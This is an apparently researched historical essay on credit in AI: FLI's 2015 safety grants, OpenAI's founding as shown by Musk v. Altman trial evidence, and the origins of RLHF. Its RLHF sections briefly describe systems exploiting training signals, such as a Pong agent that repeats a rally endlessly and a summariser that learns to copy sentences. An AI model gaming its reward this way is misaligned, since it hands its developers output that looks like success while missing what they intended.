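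Dean had testified under oath that at a meeting nine months earlier, Nixon had greeted him with praise for his work and said he was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, who had helped to plan the burglary. The transcript contains no such greeting. Neisser concluded that Dean had remembered the meeting partly as he would have liked it to go. Dean remembered a later meeting, at which he had given Nixon a prepared report, much more accurately. He was also right that Nixon knew about the cover-up, which was what the Senate most needed to know.

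Dean is only one case, and his position was nothing like Tegmark's. But the contrast between the two meetings suggests trusting Tegmark most on what he planned and did himself, especially where he had emails to consult, and less on how much it mattered to everyone else. Only a year after the conference, while the organisers' memories were fresh, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credited "this one conference" with helping to launch all of the institute's work that year. Faulty memory therefore isn't needed to explain why Tegmark put the conference at the centre.

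Tegmark's chapter is still valuable for what the public documents leave out. According to the conference page, the organisers kept journalists away so that people could speak candidly. Tegmark adds that press coverage of Musk's remark about the demon had put him off. None of the announcements mentions that Musk, eight days before he pledged the money at the conference, feared that the programme might do harm. The organisers also forbade participants to reveal who had said what, so historians depend more than usual on the organisers' recollections. Penguin Random House advertised *Life 3.0* with a line of praise from Musk, so he presumably had no strong objection to the book, but this is far from confirming what he said on the phone.

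### Three hundred applicants

The grant round offers better evidence because it produced an entry cohort, a list of about 300 applicants that existed before anyone knew which of them would succeed. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and on 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. Together they received about 7% of the total that all applicants had requested.

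Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 and estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cutoff before its contribution. The Future of Life Institute put the total at about $7 million when it announced the winners, but at $6.5 million in its later archive, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions two awards, the larger of which is $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a much smaller award of $49,310, which would help to keep one part-time researcher working on AI forecasts.

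By April 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to the institute. These figures don't show how much of the work the researchers would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but in practice continued the researchers' existing work. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. Another eight had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, who would probably have pursued similar work regardless. Some of the six projects on policy and strategy might also have gone ahead. Two more grants went to an organisation that taught reasoning skills and to its summer school.

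That makes 29 projects, and Dewey gave no such verdict on the other eight. He had low confidence in his judgments, and he wasn't an outsider, since he had helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy avoided naming most of the projects to protect their reputations, so nobody else can easily check his assessment.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 37 winning teams still appear in histories of the field. Tegmark names none of them when he describes the grant round. Among the winners, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans are now well known in AI safety, and all three had projects on how machines could learn what people value. Their prominence is weak evidence that the judges were good at spotting talent, because Russell was already famous and Christiano is known mainly for what he did later. Assessing the judges' choices would also require knowing what became of the less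 famous winners and the applicants they rejected.

About 260 applicants did not win grants, and Open Philanthropy has said it cannot share their proposals. Some may have done the research with other funding, and others may have given up on the subject. A few strong applicants from leading institutions also withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants and long forms had put them off, and that this was partly why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

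Chance also played a part. Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have advanced without him, so about a tenth of the winners may owe their grants to one reviewer's taste.

Researchers could probably answer some of these questions from the institute's files. The eight or so projects funded only because of the extra money must have looked much like the ones that just missed out. If the people behind the first group were much more likely than those behind the second to be working on AI safety five years later, the grants would be a plausible reason. The comparison would be rough with so few projects on each side, but it would be better evidence of what the grants achieved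 than the careers of the three best-known winners.

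## Who founded OpenAI, according to sworn testimony and old emails

On 28 April 2026 Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland, California, that he had come up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, recruited the key people, taught them everything he knew and provided the initial funding. This wording comes from *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, by Gold, Delouya and Maruf. The Indian Express reports that he claimed to have provided "all of the initial funding", which is much easier to test.

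Musk was suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and its investor Microsoft. He accused them of turning a charity into a business and getting rich from it. OpenAI replied that he had wanted control, failed to get it, and now hoped to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Neither side had much reason to credit the other's contribution. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the other founders had put in "sweat equity", while Musk came by every few weeks to give advice and occasionally yelled at people for being slow.

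An oath discourages lying, but witnesses can still misremember, as John Dean did about Nixon. The trial is useful to historians mainly because it brought out emails, texts and a private journal from years when the founders were still friends.

### The idea

The earliest known record is an email from Altman to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world and start-up pay for the researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

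A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would govern it. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Both exchanges are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

In these emails Altman proposes and Musk agrees, which counts against Musk's claim. Musk traces the idea further back, to arguments with Larry Page of Google, who he says called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He says he then wanted an open-source non-profit, the opposite of Google. This could also be true, since Musk may have been talking about such a laboratory before Altman wrote to him. A message from early 2015 in which Musk proposed one would greatly strengthen his case.

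The other founders remember different beginnings. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial live, Brockman testified that when he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking of doing "an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. They later went to a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss AGI, and Musk arrived an hour late. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman testified that the founders had believed no one person should control AGI. He also said he had almost not started the company because Google seemed so far ahead. Outside court, he has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start it. Several people seem to have had the idea of a rival to Google at about the same time.

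Musk did change the plan. In November 2015 Altman was still calling the laboratory "YC AI". Musk objected that it sounded like a subsidiary and should be independent, and it became independent. The evidence for his role in choosing the non-profit structure is more mixed. He testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and specifically chose not to, but Altman's first email already included a non-profit. Musk also seems to have been undecided that November. On the 20th he thought an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better, but in another email that month, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he favoured an independent charity.

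### The name

Musk has a much better claim to having named OpenAI. On 23 November 2015 Brockman sent him the three best names he and Altman had thought of the night before: Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine. Musk thought Axon sounded too much like Exxon and suggested "Freemind". Brockman then proposed "Cogito", which Musk said he would support. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reprints the exchange and lists an email of 3 December in which Musk wrote that they could call it the "Open AI Institute". The founders incorporated OpenAI five days later. Someone might have suggested the name to Musk in conversation, but none of the others seems to have claimed credit for it.

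Musk was less consistent about what the name meant. At the trial he said that "open" stood for "open source". But in January 2016 he had replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's leading scientist, wrote to him that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

### The recruits

Musk testified that he had recruited most of the top engineers and played a key role in getting Sutskever to leave Google, and that Page never spoke to Musk again afterward. Brockman told the court that he had recruited Sutskever himself. According to Local News Matters, Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, until Brockman pressed him as the announcement approached and got a yes by text message.

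The emails from launch day, 11 December, fit Brockman's story better. That morning, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone. Musk asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. If Musk had been getting Sutskever's final answer himself, he would hardly have needed to ask Altman for it.

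But the person who persuaded a recruit to accept may not be the one who made that possible. In June, before there was anyone to recruit, Altman told Musk that even his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting". Brockman sent out the offer letters in November, at $175,000 a year, to people who could earn far more elsewhere, including one with a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Musk's backing may have persuaded them that the new laboratory would last.

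Musk both attracted and worried Sutskever. According to Newsday, Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur. But before the launch, he texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, which could make work very stressful and would be hard to stop because Musk would be paying. The texts show that Sutskever expected Musk to matter, but not whether he would have stayed at Google if Musk had not been involved.

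Musk also claimed credit for getting OpenAI its computers, saying that only he could call Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and have him pick up. In April 2016 Musk did ask Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, for an early supercomputer, and Huang agreed to supply one. But Altman seems to have done the bargaining with Microsoft. That August Musk promised to call Nadella if they reached decent terms, and in September Altman sent Musk terms for $60 million of computing for $10 million.

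### The money

Brockman's draft announcement in November 2015 mentioned $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and told him to announce a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote, adding that he would cover whatever nobody else provided. In 2023 he posted online that he had donated about $100 million. Under cross-examination in 2026, he conceded that "in strict monetary terms" it was $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The $38 million included office rent.

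Musk did not provide all the initial funding. Altman testified that he had given $3.75 million when the non-profit started (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). In an email exchange that began in February 2016, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, alongside $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from other donors. Altman, too, seems to have given less than planned.

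Musk's share of the donations to OpenAI depends on the period counted. In a post summarised by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, which puts his share below a third. But according to Brockman's notes of a meeting in November 2017, Musk complained that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". That figure looks about right for the first two years. An email from August 2017 lists his gifts as $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, which together would be 68% of the roughly $46 million in revenue on OpenAI's tax returns for those years. The match may be partly luck, because some of his gifts went through another charity. Most of the other donors' money must have come later.

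The notes come from the private journal that Brockman had kept since 2010. Musk's lawyers quoted it against him, and OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The published entries are from 2017, when the founders were arguing about a for-profit company, so they are weak evidence of who had the idea in 2015. Still, Brockman wrote of Musk that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", which Musk's lawyers used as evidence of guilt. The line also suggests that Brockman thought of OpenAI as at least partly Musk's.

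| Element | Claimant | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Musk | Altman's emails to Musk of May and June 2015 | Altman made the first known written proposal; who had the idea first is not settled |
| The non-profit form | Musk | Altman's email of 25 May; Musk's of 20 November 2015 | Altman proposed it to Musk, who later backed it |
| The name | Musk | Musk's email of 3 December 2015 | Well supported |
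| Recruiting Sutskever | Musk and Brockman | Launch-day emails; Sutskever's texts to Brockman | Brockman's account of the final yes is plausible; what persuaded Sutskever is not settled |
| Recruiting the others | Musk | Brockman's offer letters; Altman's request for Musk's public support | Joint work; the shares are not settled |
| All the initial funding | Musk | Donation figures for 2016 and 2017; Altman's testimony about his own gift | Wrong about "all", but Musk was the largest early donor by far |
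| Access to computers | Musk | Emails with Huang and Altman, 2016 | Supported for Nvidia; joint work for Microsoft |

### What the jury decided

The jury had no reason to fill in such a table, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached that verdict on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

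KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* describes Musk's two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither depended on whose idea OpenAI was, so even a win for Musk would not have settled who deserves credit for founding it. The jury's finding about the deadline doesn't settle that question either, or whether Musk was right that the others had betrayed the charity.

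### Why the shares add up to too much

People who overstate their own role are not necessarily lying. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples about 20 household matters, such as making breakfast and cleaning the house. Each spouse separately marked on a line how responsible the wife and the husband were for each one. In 27 of the couples, the shares that the spouses claimed for themselves added up to more than 100%. On average, this happened for 16 of the 20 items.

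Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because the items included causing arguments, which people presumably don't want credit for. Ross and Sicoly thought people remember their own actions more easily. When they asked the spouses for examples of what each had contributed, people gave about eleven of their own and eight of their partner's. Those whose examples favored themselves more also tended to overclaim more.

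They found similar patterns outside marriage. Basketball players asked about the turning point of a recent game mostly named something their own team had done. In another experiment, graduate students judged who had been responsible for their undergraduate theses. They gave the supervisor about 17% of the responsibility when the researchers first asked them to think about their own contributions, and about a third when first asked to think about the supervisor's.

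*Many Hands Make Overlooked Work* (2016), by Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley, tested whether people overclaim more in larger groups, where there are more people to overlook. In surveys of academic co-authors and business students in study groups, overclaiming grew with group size. Two experiments that varied group size gave the same result. Overclaiming shrank when people had to consider the other members' contributions.

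Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose everyone in a group does the same amount of work, but each person remembers their own work twice as well as anyone else's. In a pair, each claims two-thirds, for a total of 133%. In a group of four, each claims two-fifths, for a total of 160%. In a group of eight, each claims about 22%, for a total of 178%. As the group grows, each person's claim sounds more modest, but the total exceeds 100% by more.

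Careless guessing may explain some of the increase. A member of a ten-person group who deserves 10% of the credit can guess 40 points too high but no more than 10 points too low, so errors tend to push the total up.

On the day OpenAI launched, Musk sent a congratulatory email to eight people and copied Altman. Four of the eight, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung, Diederik Kingma and Trevor Blackwell, rarely come up when Musk and OpenAI argue about who the founders were.

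Scaling down founders' claims of credit until they total 100% corrects for overclaiming only if everyone exaggerated by the same factor. If four founders claim 50%, 40%, 40% and 30%, or 160% in all, dividing each claim by 1.6 gives 31.25%, 25%, 25% and 18.75%. But if each founder added the same number of percentage points, we should instead subtract 15 from each claim, which leaves 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. If the fourth founder's 30% was accurate, both corrections give her too little credit.

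Rescaling also rewards boasting. If the first founder raises his claim to 80% and the others don't change theirs, his rescaled share rises from 31% to 42%, although he has done no more work.

### When everyone was necessary

Founders' claims to credit can also add up to more than 100% even when nobody exaggerates, as with the imaginary laboratory that needed Ben, Chloe and Dev. In a simpler case, a venture needs both its funder and its lead researcher, so each has a but-for impact of 100%.

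We need a different calculation to divide the venture between them. The best-known is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever the result gains when they arrive, and average over every possible order. This venture needs both the funder and the researcher, so whoever arrives second gets credit for all of it. Each arrives second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50%.

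The funder and the researcher can each truthfully say that the venture would not exist without him, even though each gets only half the credit. Musk made this claim about OpenAI under cross-examination about his donations, saying, "Without me, it would not exist." Altman had more or less agreed in February 2023, when he texted Musk that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him, according to Fortune (2026). Altman may have been flattering him, since he had just called Musk his hero and was asking him to stop attacking the company. On the witness stand, Altman called Musk a "critical contributor", which concedes less.

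Whether Musk was necessary depends partly on who else would have paid. In October 2015 Altman told him that Gates had not yet committed and that Mark Zuckerberg probably wouldn't, because he had his own AI laboratory. Musk later told Brockman that he had tried four times to get a donation from Gates, who never even came by the office. But other donors eventually gave more than $90 million. One of them, the video game developer Gabe Newell, gave over $20 million, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk considered calling OpenAI 'Freeman'*. Some of these donors may have given because Musk was already involved, so OpenAI might not have received all of that money without him.

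A smaller laboratory might have managed without Musk for a while. Altman's own $3.75 million would have paid ten researchers the original $175,000 salary for about two years, though it would not have covered their computers. But the day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000 to protect itself against counteroffers. Without Musk, Altman could perhaps have opened a laboratory but then lost its best people to DeepMind.

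The Shapley value changes a lot when someone could be replaced. Suppose the imaginary venture has two willing funders, either of whom could pay for everything. The three people can arrive in six orders. The researcher completes the venture in four of them, whenever at least one funder is already there, and each funder completes it in one. The researcher's share therefore rises to two-thirds. The original funder's share falls from half to a sixth, although he has given as much money as before, because somebody else could have given it.

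Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI, because it requires knowing how each possible combination of founders would have done if they had tried to start it. Even four founders make fifteen combinations, and we have seen the result of only one.

We would also have to decide which result we are dividing credit for. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he emailed Altman that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. ChatGPT came out four years later, after Microsoft had invested heavily and many new researchers had joined. Musk could have been necessary to OpenAI's founding in 2015 and still deserve only a small share of the credit for ChatGPT.

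## Who made reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of ChatGPT's manner came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI's safety researchers had worked on since 2017. In RLHF, a model learns from people's judgements of its outputs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, calls RLHF and similar techniques the "de facto cornerstone" of the stage of training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

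People often say that Paul Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015 and worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. When the US Department of Commerce announced in April 2024 that he would be head of safety at its new AI institute, it said, more carefully, that he had "pioneered" RLHF.

### How the method works

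Some goals are hard to define even though people can easily tell when they have been met. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. A formula that only roughly describes a good scrambled egg will often have loopholes. A person could score every attempt instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

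RLHF solves this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict what the person would think. The 2017 team used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Someone watched pairs of clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The reward model learned to predict those choices, and the robot practised to get the highest predicted score. These steps ran at the same time, so the person judged new clips as the robot improved. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

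The reward model gives each clip a score. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). With scores of 3 and 1, that chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. The 2017 team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

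The person has to stay involved throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One system playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Training a chatbot takes the same steps as training an agent to do backflips. People compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

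### What came before 2017

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, published a system called TAMER. A person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. TAMER already had a learned model of a human's judgement, but it learned that model from approval and disapproval rather than from comparisons.

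Methods that learned from comparisons followed soon afterwards. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, in France, had a program learn from an expert's preferences between its attempts at a task. In 2012 Johannes Fürnkranz and three colleagues set out a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. One of their examples was cancer treatment, where it is hard to choose a numerical penalty for a patient's death. The same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a method that learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, but they tested it with simulated answers instead of answers from real people.

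Each of the three steps therefore existed in some form by 2012, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. They also cited Fürnkranz and TAMER. Their close associates credited earlier work too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan by Jan Leike and five colleagues, cites both the 2017 paper and the Fürnkranz framework. The idea that Christiano invented the method seems to have come from people who hadn't read his paper's related work section.

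The 2017 team claimed to have scaled up learning from human feedback. Akrour's programs had controlled systems with four degrees of freedom, or worked on small problems, and relied on features that researchers chose by hand. The new method controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games without such features. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short.

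With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as systems trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and when trained on human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Qbert.

### From video games to ChatGPT

Christiano's insider account, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), gives other people much of the credit. He wrote it after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, but sharing the credit makes it less likely that he was rewriting history in his own favour. He had first posted about the idea in 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought of using computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to go straight to human feedback, which the first version might not otherwise have used.

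Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote their 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and with Tom Brown, who gave no affiliation. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and five colleagues, not including Christiano, returned to Atari games and let the system begin by copying human players.

Getting the method to work on language took longer. Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models, helped Christiano build a prototype in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. According to Christiano, Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the right place to study the problem, and in 2018 Irving started a larger team to do it.

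The team published its first results in 2019, in a paper by Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues, including Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Radford. They applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and borrowed a safeguard from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, a penalty for straying too far from the text the model would have written before this training. The method worked well for changing the style of a text. But when they trained the model to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences, apparently because the people comparing summaries had rewarded copying.

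In 2020 Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and seven colleagues tried again with larger models and trained the labellers much more closely. This time people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones. Christiano led the team by then, since Irving had left for DeepMind. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and 19 colleagues described in 2022, applied the method to requests from OpenAI's customers. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to turn the research into a product, and ChatGPT followed that November.

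These five papers have 31 authors between them. Christiano's name is on four of the five, and so is Amodei's.

### The people who did the comparing

Contractors made most of the comparisons for the 2017 experiments. They read a sentence or two about each task and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues thanked four of them by name, Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards and Heather Tran, along with "other contractors". They did not report what they paid the contractors, but as an illustration they calculated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

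The contractors' judgement sometimes worked better than the official score for training. In the driving game Enduro, the player gets points for overtaking other cars, which a beginner rarely does by accident. The contractors tended to favour any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, and the system that learned from them did better than a standard one trained on the real score.

The historian Steven Shapin described much earlier helpers of this kind in *The Invisible Technician* (1989). Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, employed assistants who ran his apparatus and made many of his observations, but his published accounts seldom name them. They tend to appear when something goes wrong. The researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave their helpers more credit, but their paper shows a similar pattern. It describes the individual effect of only one contractor, an unnamed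 person who departed from the usual schedule and made a robot's progress irregular.

By 2022 the labellers were a larger and more carefully chosen group. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them partly by how well their judgements matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and a sixth American. They generally said the pay was fair, though their employer ran the survey. The InstructGPT paper thanks its labellers by name. In May 2023 NBC News reported that American contractors working on OpenAI's models earned $15 an hour without benefits.

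People often confuse RLHF labelling with other labelling that OpenAI commissioned in Kenya. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers for the outsourcing firm Sama had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress. Their labels helped to train a filter that detects such text, which was not RLHF because the workers weren't comparing a chatbot's answers. Using their wages to describe RLHF labellers gets the labellers' pay wrong and hides how much nastier the Kenyan workers' job was.

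### Why one name survives

Part of the explanation is how academics cite one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the 2017 paper as "Christiano et al.", as is normal, and readers must check the full reference to find the other five authors. The same convention shortens the 2020 paper to "Stiennon et al.", although its four leading authors listed their names in random order.

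The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that when scientists share a result, the famous ones get too much of the credit. His evidence came largely from interviews that a younger sociologist, Harriet Zuckerman, had conducted with Nobel laureates. Merton published the article under his name alone and later admitted that she should have been a co-author.

Merton's theory doesn't fit RLHF very well. In 2017 the best-known author was probably Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Today it is Amodei, who runs Anthropic. If fame alone attracted credit, people would say one of them invented the method. Christiano's name came first on the paper, and he had written publicly about the idea at length, so anyone looking for its origin was likely to find him.

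An author list can also leave people out. The economist Matthew Ross and colleagues measured this in *Women Are Credited Less in Science Than Men* (*Nature*, 2022), using university payroll records that list everyone who worked on a grant, whether or not they were credited. Across 9,778 research teams, women were about 13% less likely than men to be named on an article their team produced, and about 58% less likely to be named on a patent. The team also surveyed more than 2,400 scientists, and 43% of the women and 38% of the men said somebody had left them off a paper they had contributed to. The survey figures are less reliable, because people may overestimate their own contributions. Nobody has published similar payroll records for OpenAI, so we don't know how many engineers worked on RLHF without becoming authors.

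### Whether making it work matters more

Admirers of Christiano can reply, with good reason, that publishing an idea first matters less than making it work and getting people to use it. Nobody could have trained a chatbot with Akrour's method as it stood in 2012, and five years passed before anyone showed that something like it could work at the scale of modern systems. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Soon after ChatGPT's release, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, all the laboratories were using RLHF and its variants to align their models.

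But if the credit should go to whoever made the method work and got it adopted, Christiano has to share it with Irving, who brought it to language models, Lowe, who helped turn it into a product, and the labellers, whose closer training coincided with much better summaries in 2020. Akrour loses credit by this standard, and dozens of people at OpenAI and DeepMind share in it. Christiano probably still has one of the largest shares, because he had the plan early, was first author of the paper that showed it could scale, and later ran the team.

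Whether RLHF would have arrived without him is a separate question. In 1961 Merton argued that most discoveries are made independently by more than one person. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams and two involved nine. Their collection can't show how common multiple discovery is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

Other researchers published methods close to RLHF. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley published a method for inferring what people value in driving from their comparisons of pairs of simulated car journeys. In September 2019, the month the Ziegler paper came out, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a summariser trained against a model of human ratings. Neither was a complete substitute for RLHF, because Sadigh's method depended on hand-chosen features and Böhm's used only about 2,500 rated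 summaries. Still, given this work, someone would probably have combined human judgements, a learned reward and a language model within a few years anyway.

Other laboratories were slow to adopt the method, though. Discussing DeepMind's early chatbot Sparrow, Hassabis said he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind announced two months before ChatGPT. But Irving led Sparrow after moving from OpenAI, so Sparrow isn't independent evidence that the method would have spread without the original group.

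### Blame

Habryka was criticizing Christiano. He thought RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. People who praise Christiano for the method behind ChatGPT make the same causal claim but approve of the result.

Christiano disputes the claim itself. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it mattered more that ordinary people could easily talk to it and that few had noticed how good language models had become. He "wildly" guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten, and that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. That comes to three to six days in four years, which matches his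 other estimate of "a few days".

We would normally suspect that such a figure is too high, because people tend to overclaim, but he was answering an accusation and so had a reason to aim low. He also argues that other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. To the extent that this is true, his work did less good as well as less harm, although he could reply that it still mattered for safety researchers to gain the experience early.

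In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) sided with Habryka. He cited OpenAI's finding that labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. According to Ngo, the larger model had learned from examples of good answers, so the comparison bears directly on Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well. But OpenAI had trained the small model to please labellers, and Ngo relayed Beth Barnes's warning that this probably exaggerated the small model's advantage. He found that plausible but didn't think it changed much. His other example, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, avoids this problem. He said it did not have RLHF, and it became notorious for its unhinged replies.

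RLHF is part of Ngo's larger argument that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, played a "major role" in pushing AI forward over the past decade. They were a small group, and his history follows just a few of them. Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model. John Schulman, a co-author of a well-known safety paper, worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and ChatGPT reused much of its code. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI in these years, and he includes himself among the people he criticises.

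Ngo's evidence is strongest for DeepMind. Its leaders doubted that language alone could take AI very far, and Irving arrived knowing first-hand what OpenAI was doing. If he had stayed at OpenAI, DeepMind might have started later. The evidence is weaker for AI progress as a whole. Ngo set out to trace what alignment researchers did, so he says little about the chip designers or the Google researchers who invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these models. By his own account, GPT-1 was mainly the work of Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and Schulman worked primarily on reinforcement learning. A looser definition of "alignment researcher" credits alignment researchers with more of the progress. Christiano had similarly complained to Habryka that if every cause of the AI boom were as large as its critics claimed, the causes would add up to far more than 100%.

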